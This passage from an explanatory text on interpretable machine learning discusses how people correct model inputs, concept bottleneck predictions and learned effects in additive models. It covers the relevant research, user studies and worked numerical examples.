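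An open formula does not guarantee that anyone checks the inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case involving a very simple scoring system, in which someone mistyped part of a defendant's criminal history as much lower than it was. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Even when the inputs are correct, staff can use the wrong score. According to Rudin and colleagues, Broward County has used the COMPAS score meant for parole to make pretrial decisions.

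### Clean values in a model trained on messy records

A person can correct the right value, update everything derived from it and still get an answer that is somewhat off. This happens when the records that trained the model contained the same sort of errors as the file. Write each recorded value as the true value $x$ plus a random error $u$ that has nothing to do with $x$. If the true slope is $\beta$, an ordinary linear regression with this one input will on average estimate

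$$\beta^* = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the errors. The regression slope is the covariance of the input with the outcome, divided by the variance of the input. Random errors increase the variance but not the covariance, so the weight shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation.

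The smaller weight is right as long as the inputs contain errors. If people have two prior offences on average, a recorded six is more likely to be an overcount than an undercount, and a good prediction allows for that. Once somebody has checked the file and found the true number, the prediction no longer needs this allowance, but the unchanged model still makes it.

For the invented defendant the effect is small. Suppose true numbers of prior offences have an average of 2 and a variance of 4, and the errors have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the model's weight of 0.7 corresponds to a true weight of 0.875. (The formula is exact for linear regression and only approximate for logistic regression.) With a checked value $x$ and an average of $\mu$, the answer that the person ought to get differs from the rerun by

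$$\beta(1-\lambda)(x-\mu) = 0.875 \times 0.2 \times (1-2) = -0.175$$

on the log-odds scale. The risk should be about 13.4% rather than 15.5%.

The size of this gap depends on how far the true value is from the average, not on the size of the typing error. If a defendant's true number is two, the rerun would be right however wrong the file had been. If the true number is six, the log-odds would be too low by 0.7, which is as much as the model adds for one extra offence.

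Errors in real records may not average out to zero, which the formula assumes they do, because courts may omit offences more often than they add false ones. If age is related to the number of offences, fitting the model also shifts some of the weight lost by the noisy count to age, and correcting the count doesn't shift it back. The model has to be refitted on checked records, which is much more work than correcting one file.

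### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Rodríguez checked his form because the score had hurt him. The defendant in California had no reason to complain about a score that was too low. If people look for errors only when they dislike a score, the scores as a whole can become biased even if every correction is accurate.

Suppose a model estimates risk for 1,000 defendants, and errors in their records make the score 20 percentage points too high for 50 of them and 20 points too low for another 50. These errors cancel out in the group average. If all 50 people with inflated scores complain and get a rerun, while nobody checks the rest, the number of wrong scores halves and those 50 people are treated more fairly. But the remaining wrong scores are all too low, so the scores now understate risk by an average of one percentage point across the group (50 × 20 / 1,000).

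Officials who recheck only the scores that look too low would create the opposite bias. Selective checking can also bias the score in a single file, if a lawyer stops looking after finding the first error that helps the client. An agency can avoid this by choosing files to check at random, or by checking every input in a file once anyone disputes one.

Not everyone with an inflated score will complain. Rodríguez had friends who shared their results, and he was persistent enough to write to lawyers and file a grievance. A prisoner with the same wrong answer but neither advantage would probably have kept the score and never learned that one answer caused it.

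### When is checking worth it?

People who check inputs will also change some that were right. Whether checking helps overall depends on how common errors are and how well people can tell them from correct values. The following calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from a study.

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong inputs that the checker detects and fixes, and $f$ the share of right inputs that the checker mistakenly changes. A right correction gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$. The average gain per input is then $p\,d\,G$, the average loss is $(1-p)\,f\,L$, and checking pays when

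$$p\,d\,G > (1-p)\,f\,L$$

Suppose $p$ = 0.05, $d$ = 0.6, $f$ = 0.1, $G$ = 10 and $L$ = 3. The left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.285, so checking is barely worthwhile if we ignore the checker's time. In 1,000 inputs, the checker fixes 30 of the 50 errors and spoils 95 of the 950 correct values. About three quarters of the changes are mistakes, and checking helps overall only because each right correction gains 10 while each wrong one loses 3.

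If only 2% of inputs are wrong, the left side falls to 0.12 and the right side rises to 0.294, so checking does more harm than good. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.8%.

In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. A checker who caught every error but had the same false-alarm rate would break even at 2.9%. Halving the false alarms instead, with detection still at 60%, would lower the break-even point to 2.4%. An agency might do this by requiring a document, such as a court record, before anyone changes a value, but this would also block some valid corrections.

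A larger weight on an input increases both the gain from a right correction and the loss from a wrong one, so it need not change which side of the inequality is larger. Because checking a heavily weighted input can change the output more, there is a reason to start with those inputs when time is short and the checker is reliable.

Measured error rates for the inputs of working models are hard to find. At the illustrative 1% rate, if errors are independent, about 40% of COMPAS questionnaires would have two or more wrong entries among their 137 answers. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that even this rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. If only 26 questions count towards a score, 23% of forms would have an error that could affect it. A 1% rate is also far below the break-even point in the example, so checking every answer with the level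 of skill assumed there would make the scores worse.

Error rates vary between inputs, however. In the Broward County data, Rudin and colleagues set aside fewer than ten people per score because their ages looked wrong, and they consider the age data high quality. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) examines mistakes in the worksheets that court professionals fill in to calculate recommended sentences. Error rates were lower for common offences and for staff who completed more worksheets. A court with few errors overall could therefore check only the forms for unusual offences or from inexperienced staff. If 8% of the inputs on those forms were wrong, the two sides of the inequality would be 0.48 and 0.276, and checking would clearly be worthwhile.

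## Can a person correct what the model has inferred?

Some mistakes are in a model's input, as when a clerk mistypes the number of prior offences. When a model misreads a photograph, the input is right and the mistake is in something the model inferred from it, such as the colour of a bird's bill. Most image models give people no way to correct that kind of mistake, because they compute the answer from the pixels through a huge number of intermediate values, few of which correspond to anything a person could name.

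Concept bottleneck models do give people a way in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe them as two models in a row:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\hat{c}$ is a list of predicted values for concepts the developers chose in advance, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. Because $f$ receives only these values, a person can make a concept intervention just by changing one of them and rerunning $f$.

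Take an invented model that tells yellow-billed cuckoos from black-billed ones. It uses two concepts, "yellow bill" and "reddish wings", with values from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and combines them like this:

log-odds of yellow-billed = −1.5 + 3 × (yellow bill) + 2 × (reddish wings)

For a photograph taken in low evening sun, $g$ gives 0.8 for the yellow bill and 0.2 for the reddish wings. The log-odds are −1.5 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the model's answer is yellow-billed, with a probability of 79%. A birdwatcher sees that the bill is black and only looks yellow in that light, so she changes the 0.8 to 0. The log-odds fall to −1.1, and the answer becomes black-billed, with a probability of 75%.

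Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be most useful where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, many people can tell the colour of a bird's wing without knowing the species.

An intervention changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling could improve the prediction, but even if lowering that value lowered the predicted severity, it would not mean that reducing the patient's swelling treats the arthritis.

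The main burden falls on developers, who need training examples with labels for every concept. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to intervene on networks built without a bottleneck, using only a small set of examples with concept labels.

### Three ways to train the model

Developers can train $g$ and $f$ in different ways, and their choice affects how much corrections help. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values and $g$ learns to predict those values separately. In sequential training, developers train $g$ first and then train $f$ on its predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

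$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small $\lambda$, the concept values can drift away from the truth if that improves the answers.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. One was grading the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 x-ray records and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was identifying 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes. Before any corrections, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network on the x-rays, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade. On the birds, the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

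They then simulated an expert with an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of a concept in the dataset. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error on the x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became much more accurate, but only after the oracle had corrected several groups of attributes. It picked the groups in random order, and many were probably irrelevant to the bird.

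The independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. This makes sense because its $f$ had learned from true values, while the $f$ in the other two models had learned from predictions, which differ from true values. The bird models had a related problem, because the $f$ of the joint and sequential models took raw scores rather than probabilities. The oracle couldn't enter a 1 for "present", so it entered a high score from the training data instead. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error before any corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

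A model's accuracy before correction is a poor predictor of how much corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues simplified $f$ to a linear formula for the x-ray task, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Koh and colleagues saw a hint in the x-ray results that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but said careful human studies would be needed to show this. The oracle had big advantages over a person. Radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so anyone who knows all ten true values already has most of the information needed to decide it. For the birds, Koh and colleagues had given every member of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings. The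 oracle therefore supplied what is typical of the correct species, even where the individual bird looked different. It did skip body parts not visible in the photograph, but Koh and colleagues still call these results optimistic.

### Leakage

In one case, a joint x-ray model, supplying the true concepts made the answers slightly worse. The model was trained with $\lambda$ = 0.01, which put very little weight on getting the concepts right. Koh and colleagues attributed the worse answers to concept values that matched the true concepts less well. Such values can carry information about the answer beyond the concept they are named after, which researchers call leakage.

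Suppose the cuckoo model also has to recognise the mangrove cuckoo, which has a yellow bill too. With a small $\lambda$, joint training might produce a $g$ that gives 0.9 for most yellow bills but 0.6 for a yellow bill surrounded by mangroves. Both values count as "yellow" because they are above 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but $f$ can use the difference between them to separate the species. If a birdwatcher looks at a mangrove cuckoo, confirms that its bill is yellow and replaces the 0.6 with a 1, this removes the clue about the background. The model's prediction then changes from the correct species to "yellow-billed cuckoo", even though the birdwatcher was right about the bill.

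*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with models trained to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using concepts such as the shape of the head. The researchers "corrected" each model with its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present, so accuracy should not fall if the model relies only on the named concepts.

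Rounding the models' own concept values sharply reduced accuracy in models trained with automatically generated concepts or concept labels, by about as much as entering the true values did. The standard concept bottleneck model trained on labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified 71.9% of robots correctly without corrections. After the researchers corrected every concept, it classified 53.6% correctly, barely better than guessing. Models trained on accurate labels gained more from the true values than from their own rounded ones, as they should.

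A correction also can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. In one version of the robot task, the concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. With every listed concept correct, the standard model classified 77% of the robots with those four shapes correctly and 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was about 86%, below the 88% of an ordinary network. With a complete list, corrections raised the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92%. The apartment formula had a similar flaw because it had no term for unusual layouts.

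### Getting more out of each correction

People won't check 112 attributes for every photograph, so much of the research since 2020 aims to get more benefit from a few corrections, for example by working out which concepts a person should check first.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a second model, a sum of small decision trees that take yes-or-no concepts as inputs, to imitate $f$. For each case, they rank groups of up to three concepts by how much the group's contribution varies between the possible answers. A group that adds about the same amount to every answer can be corrected later, because correcting it is unlikely to change which answer scores highest. On bird photographs, this ranking found more useful concepts than random order or a ranking based on a linear formula.

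They also tried it on text, including a restaurant review that a model had rated five stars instead of four. The ranking identified "customer expectations", a concept the model had wrongly predicted was in the review, and correcting it fixed the rating. The other rankings did not identify this concept. The model had got every text example wrong, so this test could not show how often a person following the ranking would change a right answer to a wrong one.

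Even well-chosen checks take time. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the trade-off with a model that checks whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. Its 27 concepts stand for the rows, columns and blocks, each of which is either correct or not. The model answers only when it is confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target, and otherwise asks a person to verify some of the concepts. They define the work saved as

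$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards the model decides} - \text{average share of concepts the person checks}$$

When the handwriting was hard to read, the standard model decided 58.8% of boards alone, 70.6% if a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, and 88.5% if the person checked them all. After subtracting the work of checking, the work saved was 58.8% with no checking and 66.6% with either amount of checking, so checking concepts beyond the third took as much work as it saved.

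Corrections would also be more effective if changing one concept updated related ones. In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting "yellow breast" does not change "yellow belly", although birds with one often have the other. The earlier problem with the count of prior offences was easier because software could recalculate "three or more offences" exactly, whereas a yellow breast only makes a yellow belly more likely.

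Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, handle this with a score called energy, which is low when a photograph, a set of concepts and a species fit together well:

$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$$

The first two terms compare the photograph with the species and with each concept. The last compares the concepts with one another and with the species. To make a prediction, the software searches for the combination of concepts and species with the lowest energy. After a person fixes "yellow breast", the software works out how likely the remaining concepts and the species are, given both the photograph and the correction, so the value for "yellow belly" can change even though the person corrected only "yellow breast".

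A mistaken correction could presumably spread in the same way. On the robots, the energy-based model did not benefit from a few corrections, even when they were all true. With a complete list of concepts, it got 87.3% right without corrections, 85.0% after at most one, 85.4% after up to three and 91.0% after all of them.

People could also avoid making the same correction twice. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes to the model. When a new photograph resembles one that the model got wrong before, the software can warn the person or apply the old correction automatically. This only helps with errors in the concepts, since $f$ can still compute a wrong answer from correct concepts. The software would also keep applying a bad correction until someone noticed.

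### Corrections that no person made

Many papers still report the benefits of "human intervention" without testing it with people. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a model that compares the concepts in an image with those in a written label. For each test image, they increased the values of the concepts that the dataset's labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on a set of bird photographs.

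The labels mattered, because the same edits with shuffled labels lowered accuracy to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on the birds. With the labels unshuffled, the edits fixed 60.67% of the wrong answers on the birds but also made 9.92% of the right answers wrong. That is about 830 answers fixed and 440 made wrong, since the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

These corrections came from dataset labels rather than from people using the model, and the labels themselves may not have been made by humans. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images with an object detector, restricted to concepts associated with each image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, each correction also gave the model a hint about that class.

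The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns an image into a caption and then classifies the caption. In the paper's "human intervention" test, a program adds the top concept of the correct class to the caption. This raises accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes that the model most often gets wrong, which shows that the classifier responds to concepts in the caption. A person could give the same help only if they knew which concept to add.

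Medical studies have used oracles too. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) took the concepts the model had got wrong in cancer images and replaced them with the true ones. This improved the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper acknowledges that the test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* simulated a clinician who replaced every concept for skin lesion images with its true value, and the diagnoses improved on every dataset.

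### Clinicians and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues let people make the corrections. They asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The clinicians saw a concept bottleneck model's diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could change any of these values with a slider and see the diagnosis update. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

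The seven clinicians who used the sliders got 78.6% of their diagnoses right (55 of 70), compared with 78.0% (39 of 50) for the five who did not. With one more wrong diagnosis, the slider users would have scored lower than the others.

The model alone was right on 70% of these photographs, so both groups beat it. But Furby and colleagues did not measure how well the clinicians did without the model, so the study can't show synergy. The clinicians might have scored 78% with no help. The clinicians also chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

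In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each, the first of them without a model. In the other games, a model read the cards from an image, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. A published strategy guide determined the right move. Players had either a strong model, which chose the right move for 98.9% of test images, or a weaker one, which managed 81.3%. The researchers had trained the weaker model on aces and sevens with a different design. (The paper's discussion of the results gives 99.8% and 96.4% instead, but those are the accuracies of the concepts.)

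Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. The percentages below show how often players chose the right move.

| Display | Used the sliders | Did not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, concepts and sliders | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Weaker model, with saliency maps as well | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| Strong model, concepts and sliders | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Strong model, with saliency maps as well | 83.4% | 83.4% |

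Players who used the sliders did better only with the weaker model. Among all players who had sliders, the difference was not significant (p = 0.195). With the strong model, people would probably have done much better by copying its suggestions.

The paper's table also gives an average of 83.3% for everyone who used the sliders, which can't be right because the figure for each of the four groups of slider users is higher. The labels for users and non-users look swapped, which would make the averages 84.7% for users and 83.3% for non-users. The table's overall rows for the strong and weaker models also just repeat the results for players who saw no concepts.

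Clinicians and players using the weaker blackjack model often made the concepts more accurate by correcting them. But when the models recalculated their answers from the corrected concepts, only the weaker blackjack model's answers improved. The other models' answers were no better, and sometimes worse.

Seeing the concepts may have helped players more than changing them did. Players who saw the concepts but had no sliders to change them chose the right move more often than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). They scored 91.0% against 84.6% with the strong model, and 81.4% against 78.1% with the weaker one.

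Furby and colleagues also conclude that interventions increased trust, which they measured by how often people agreed with the model. The evidence from clinicians is weak. When clinicians moved a slider, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time and with its last diagnosis equally often. Agreement reaches 78.1% only if it includes matches with any diagnosis that appeared while they were moving the sliders.

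### Why people's corrections help less

Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the oracle, which never makes a mistake, with a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. With a complete list of concepts, the oracle's corrections improved the standard model by an average of 7.4 percentage points, while the expert's improved it by 2.6.

The expert helped more when correcting fewer concepts. The model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one uncertain concept, but only to 86.0% when the expert went through all of them. The model did no better than guessing at whether a robot had knees, so an expert who was right 80% of the time was a big improvement there. For concepts the model already identified well, the same expert was more likely to introduce errors.

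It also matters which concepts the person gets wrong. A language model's corrections were right about as often as the simulated expert's, but they lowered the standard model's score by 0.8 points. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results reversed.

Developers can't easily protect a model from bad corrections without also making good ones less effective. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared designs that let different amounts of information bypass the concepts. The more the answer depended on the concepts, the more right corrections improved it and wrong ones harmed it.

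People also correct far less than an oracle does. The clinicians used the sliders on about a quarter of their cases and changed two or three concepts each time. In the bird-photograph experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a regression suggests that a typical participant who could change concepts did so on about 12% of photographs where the model had got concepts wrong and about 3% where it had got them right. The figures are about 35% and 10% if participants who never changed anything are excluded. Participants chose sensibly where to intervene, but they changed nothing on most of the photographs where the model had got concepts wrong.

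Some of the changes were probably not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as error correction if the person moved a concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1. Of the clinicians' 93 changes, 48 met that description, as did 83 of the blackjack players' 243. In many of the others, people seem to have been testing how the model would react, sometimes putting the slider back afterwards. Such testing can teach someone how a model works, but it makes the model's accuracy after a change hard to interpret, because a player who tries a wrong card total may not intend to follow the resulting advice.

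Even an accurate correction may not change the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes did. Furby and colleagues think the model relies on different concepts than people do, and they cite earlier work in which a model performed worse with concepts that people had identified than with concepts it had predicted itself. A clinician may correct a feature that they consider very important but the model barely uses, which makes the list of concepts more accurate without changing the diagnosis. Someone who notices that the model has misread a lesion can also discount its advice and make the diagnosis themselves, without using the sliders.

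### Were these the first studies with people?

Furby and colleagues' claim to have run the first human studies of people working with concept bottleneck models on a joint task holds only in a narrow sense. They describe a 2023 study by Mysore and colleagues in which people edited the concepts in a document recommendation system based on a non-standard version of these models. They also discuss a 2024 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people labelled images with a model's help. Participants who could choose which parts of the image the model used were right 72.68% of the time, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions. They were selecting parts of an image rather than correcting a named concept, but the result resembles what happened with the clinicians.

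People's edits worked much better in the recommender study, where they improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47% compared with the initial concept values. One likely reason is that the concepts described the users' own interests. People can usually judge what they want to read better than a recommender can predict it, whereas a clinician can be wrong about whether a lesion has scale.

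## How can a person change an outdated assumption and rerun the model?

A person who corrects an input or a concept changes the answer for one case. A mistake the model learned from past data affects every similar case, so the person has to change the model itself. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. It learned from the records of 14,199 patients that people with asthma are less likely to die than people without it. Researchers suspect this is because hospitals treated asthmatic patients earlier and more intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it might deny asthmatic patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

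A doctor who sees this problem could have the model refitted with a constraint, edit the asthma effect by hand, or look for another model that fits the old data about equally well but treats asthma differently. Each option changes the predictions for many patients at once, so a bad change can do much more damage than a bad correction to one patient's file.

### Refitting under a condition

The additive models in this section divide each input into ranges, called bins, and give each bin a weight. For a yes-or-no outcome, the general formula for a constrained rerun becomes

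$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i(w)}\right) + \text{Penalty}(w) \quad \text{subject to the person's condition}$$

where $s_i(w)$ is the sum of the baseline and the weights that apply to past case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term is small when the model gave high probabilities to what actually happened. If $w_{j,k}$ is the weight for bin $k$ of input $j$, common conditions look like this:

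| What the person wants | Condition |
|---|---|
| Risk never falls as the input rises (a monotone effect) | $w_{j,1} \le w_{j,2} \le w_{j,3} \le \dots$ |
| The effect stays within limits (a bounded weight) | $a \le w_{j,k} \le b$ |
| The model ignores the input (a forbidden feature) | $w_{j,k} = 0$ for every $k$ |

A person who is less certain can ask for a soft condition, which the fitting algorithm may break at a price. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, does this for models made of if-then rules. The algorithm minimises roughly

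$$\text{errors on past cases} + c\,n \times \text{number of the person's rules left out}$$

With 1,000 past cases and $c$ = 0.05, the method leaves out one of the person's rules only if doing so avoids more than 50 errors. Someone has to choose $c$, and that choice determines whether the rule or the data prevails when they disagree.

Nair tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, using models to predict whether X had won. When trained on only 5% of the boards, a model without rules got a median of 59% right, while a model given all eight winning lines got every board right. But those rules were true by definition. In a second test, on 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), a rule about which drugs doctors should combine made little difference to accuracy.

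Refitting also changes the other weights, as it did in the bakery example, so forbidding a feature may not remove its influence. Suppose the asthma weight is −0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the records also show who uses an inhaler, which has no effect of its own. Nine in ten inhaler users have asthma, compared with one in twenty of everyone else. If the doctor forbids asthma and refits the model with the inhaler as its only other input, the inhaler's weight becomes about

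$$-0.5 \times (0.90 - 0.05) = -0.425$$

This is exact for linear regression and approximate here. The model no longer uses asthma, but most asthmatic patients still get nearly the same low score.

### Editing the curve by hand

Editing a single weight and leaving the others alone avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this called GAM Changer, named after generalized additive models, the full name for these additive models. It plots each input's contribution as a curve. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect, or make it monotone with as little change as possible. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or for a chosen group. It also keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes.

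Wang and colleagues used the tool on the pneumonia model with a physician. They deleted the asthma effect, so the model gave asthmatic patients an average risk. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, to about that of someone 30 years younger. The drop could come from having so few patients of that age, or people who live that long might really be more resilient. The physicians worried that very old patients would lose care they needed, so the team raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones.

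The age edit lowered accuracy by only 0.0004 because accuracy was averaged over 5,000 patients and the edit affected just 28 of them. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which is 7% of the affected group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy barely changes with small edits, so the tool also reports results for the selected group. The 5,000 patients came from the model's training data, so the check did not show how the edited model would do on new patients.

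Some edits reflect values rather than facts. In a model for sepsis in children, the team raised the predicted risk for implausibly low blood pressures because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, even though many of these readings were probably measurement errors. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so they might make the opposite edit there.

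Experts also disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave people with almost no debt slightly lower scores than people with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. All seven participants enjoyed using the editing tool, but the study did not test whether their edits improved predictions.

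### The set of good models

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, point out that a hand-edited model may no longer perform well. They limit the person's choice to models that do. If $L(w)$ is the total loss, including penalties, of a model with weights $w$, the Rashomon set is

$$R(\theta) = \{\, w : L(w) \le \theta \,\}$$

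where $\theta$ is the highest loss that still counts as good. In most of their experiments, it is 1% above the lowest loss they found. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same murder.

An additive model's weights can vary continuously, so the set contains infinitely many models and nobody can list them. Zhong and colleagues describe it by its shape instead. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss rises approximately like a bowl:

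$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{T} H (w-w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ measures how steep the bowl is in each direction. All the points below a given height in such a bowl form an ellipse if there are two weights, and an ellipsoid if there are more. The ellipsoid is long in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. Zhong and colleagues start from this shape and adjust it until it is as large as possible while nearly every model inside still meets the threshold. The result is

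$$(w-w_c)^{T} Q\,(w-w_c) \le 1$$

where $w_c$ is the centre and $Q$ sets the shape. If someone wants a simpler model with fewer bins, they can merge neighbouring bins by requiring equal weights. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid, which is itself an ellipsoid. Calculating the slice takes less than a thousandth of a second, whereas fitting a new ellipsoid from scratch takes 5 to 18 minutes.

An invented lender shows how much freedom such a set leaves. Suppose that a share $s$ of past borrowers had variable-rate loans, and that a fraction $p$ of them defaulted. The best model predicts this rate correctly. A model that predicts $q$ instead, and is otherwise the same, has an extra loss of

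$$s\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Suppose $p$ is 30% and the lowest loss is 0.5, so the set allows an extra loss of 0.005. If half of all borrowers in the data had variable-rate loans, the set includes only predictions between about 24% and 37%. If only 1% had such loans, it includes predictions between about 3% and 77%. People can therefore change the prediction for a group more when the data include fewer borrowers from that group.

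Zhong and colleagues found a real example in a model of intensive-care patients. Its curve for a measure of lung function had a deep dip at around 330. They drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. Of these, 7,012 had a drop in the same place, but some of the others had a jump. Only about 0.01% of patients fell in that bin, so the curve's value there could vary widely between models with almost no effect on the loss.

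### Three requests about blood pressure

In another model, which predicts diabetes, the curve for blood pressure mostly falls but jumps at around 60. Zhong and colleagues considered what might happen if different users wanted to remove the jump.

One user asks for a curve that never rises. The software looks for the model closest to the centre of the ellipsoid that meets this condition:

$$\min_{w}\ (w-w_c)^{T} Q\,(w-w_c) \quad \text{subject to } w_{j,k} \ge w_{j,k+1} \text{ for every } k$$

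If the minimum is at most 1, the model is in the set. It was, and the search took 0.04 seconds.

A second user draws the curve they want, raising the part to the left of the jump to meet the part on the right. The third draws a different curve that puts both parts at the same level. Neither curve is in the set. For a requested model $w_{\text{req}}$ outside the set, the software returns the nearest model inside it:

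$$\min_{w}\ \lVert w-w_{\text{req}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } (w-w_c)^{T} Q\,(w-w_c) \le 1$$

Each of these searches took about 0.002 seconds, and both of the returned curves still have a small step up at 60.

The first user got what they wanted because they asked for a general property and let the software find weights that had it. The other two specified the exact shape, which left the software less room to fit the data. Someone who only believes that risk shouldn't jump is therefore better off stating that belief than drawing a curve.

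Zhong and colleagues report that models in their approximate set predict about equally well on held-out data. But the small steps that remained show that when a person's request conflicts strongly enough with the old data, the software returns a compromise, even if the person is right.

### Removing learned examples from an image model

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to image models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, called prototypes. Such a model might identify a bird partly because its wing resembles a wing in a training photograph. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A person can see that a prototype shows a patch of background, but removing it properly has usually required retraining the network.

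The new method, Proto-RSet, keeps the prototypes and the rest of the network fixed and varies only the last layer's weights. This makes the problem similar to the one Zhong and colleagues solved, and the good models again form an approximate ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, the software takes the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. If there is no such slice, the software reports that every good model uses that prototype. Removing a prototype can also change the other weights. In one bird model, the weight on a rather different prototype roughly doubled. As with the inhaler, the person then needs to check what the model relies on instead.

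Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on three collections of images (birds, cars and dogs) with six kinds of network. Once they had a trained model, computing the set took less than 20 minutes, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. They removed up to 100 prototypes at random from each model, and accuracy on test images stayed about the same or rose slightly.

In an experiment with 31 online workers, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, so that the model learned to recognise the squares. They then asked the workers to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing. Accuracy on validation images fell by 0.5 percentage points on average. An earlier method that retrains the network needed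 94 minutes of computing for the same removals, and its effect on accuracy varied much more.

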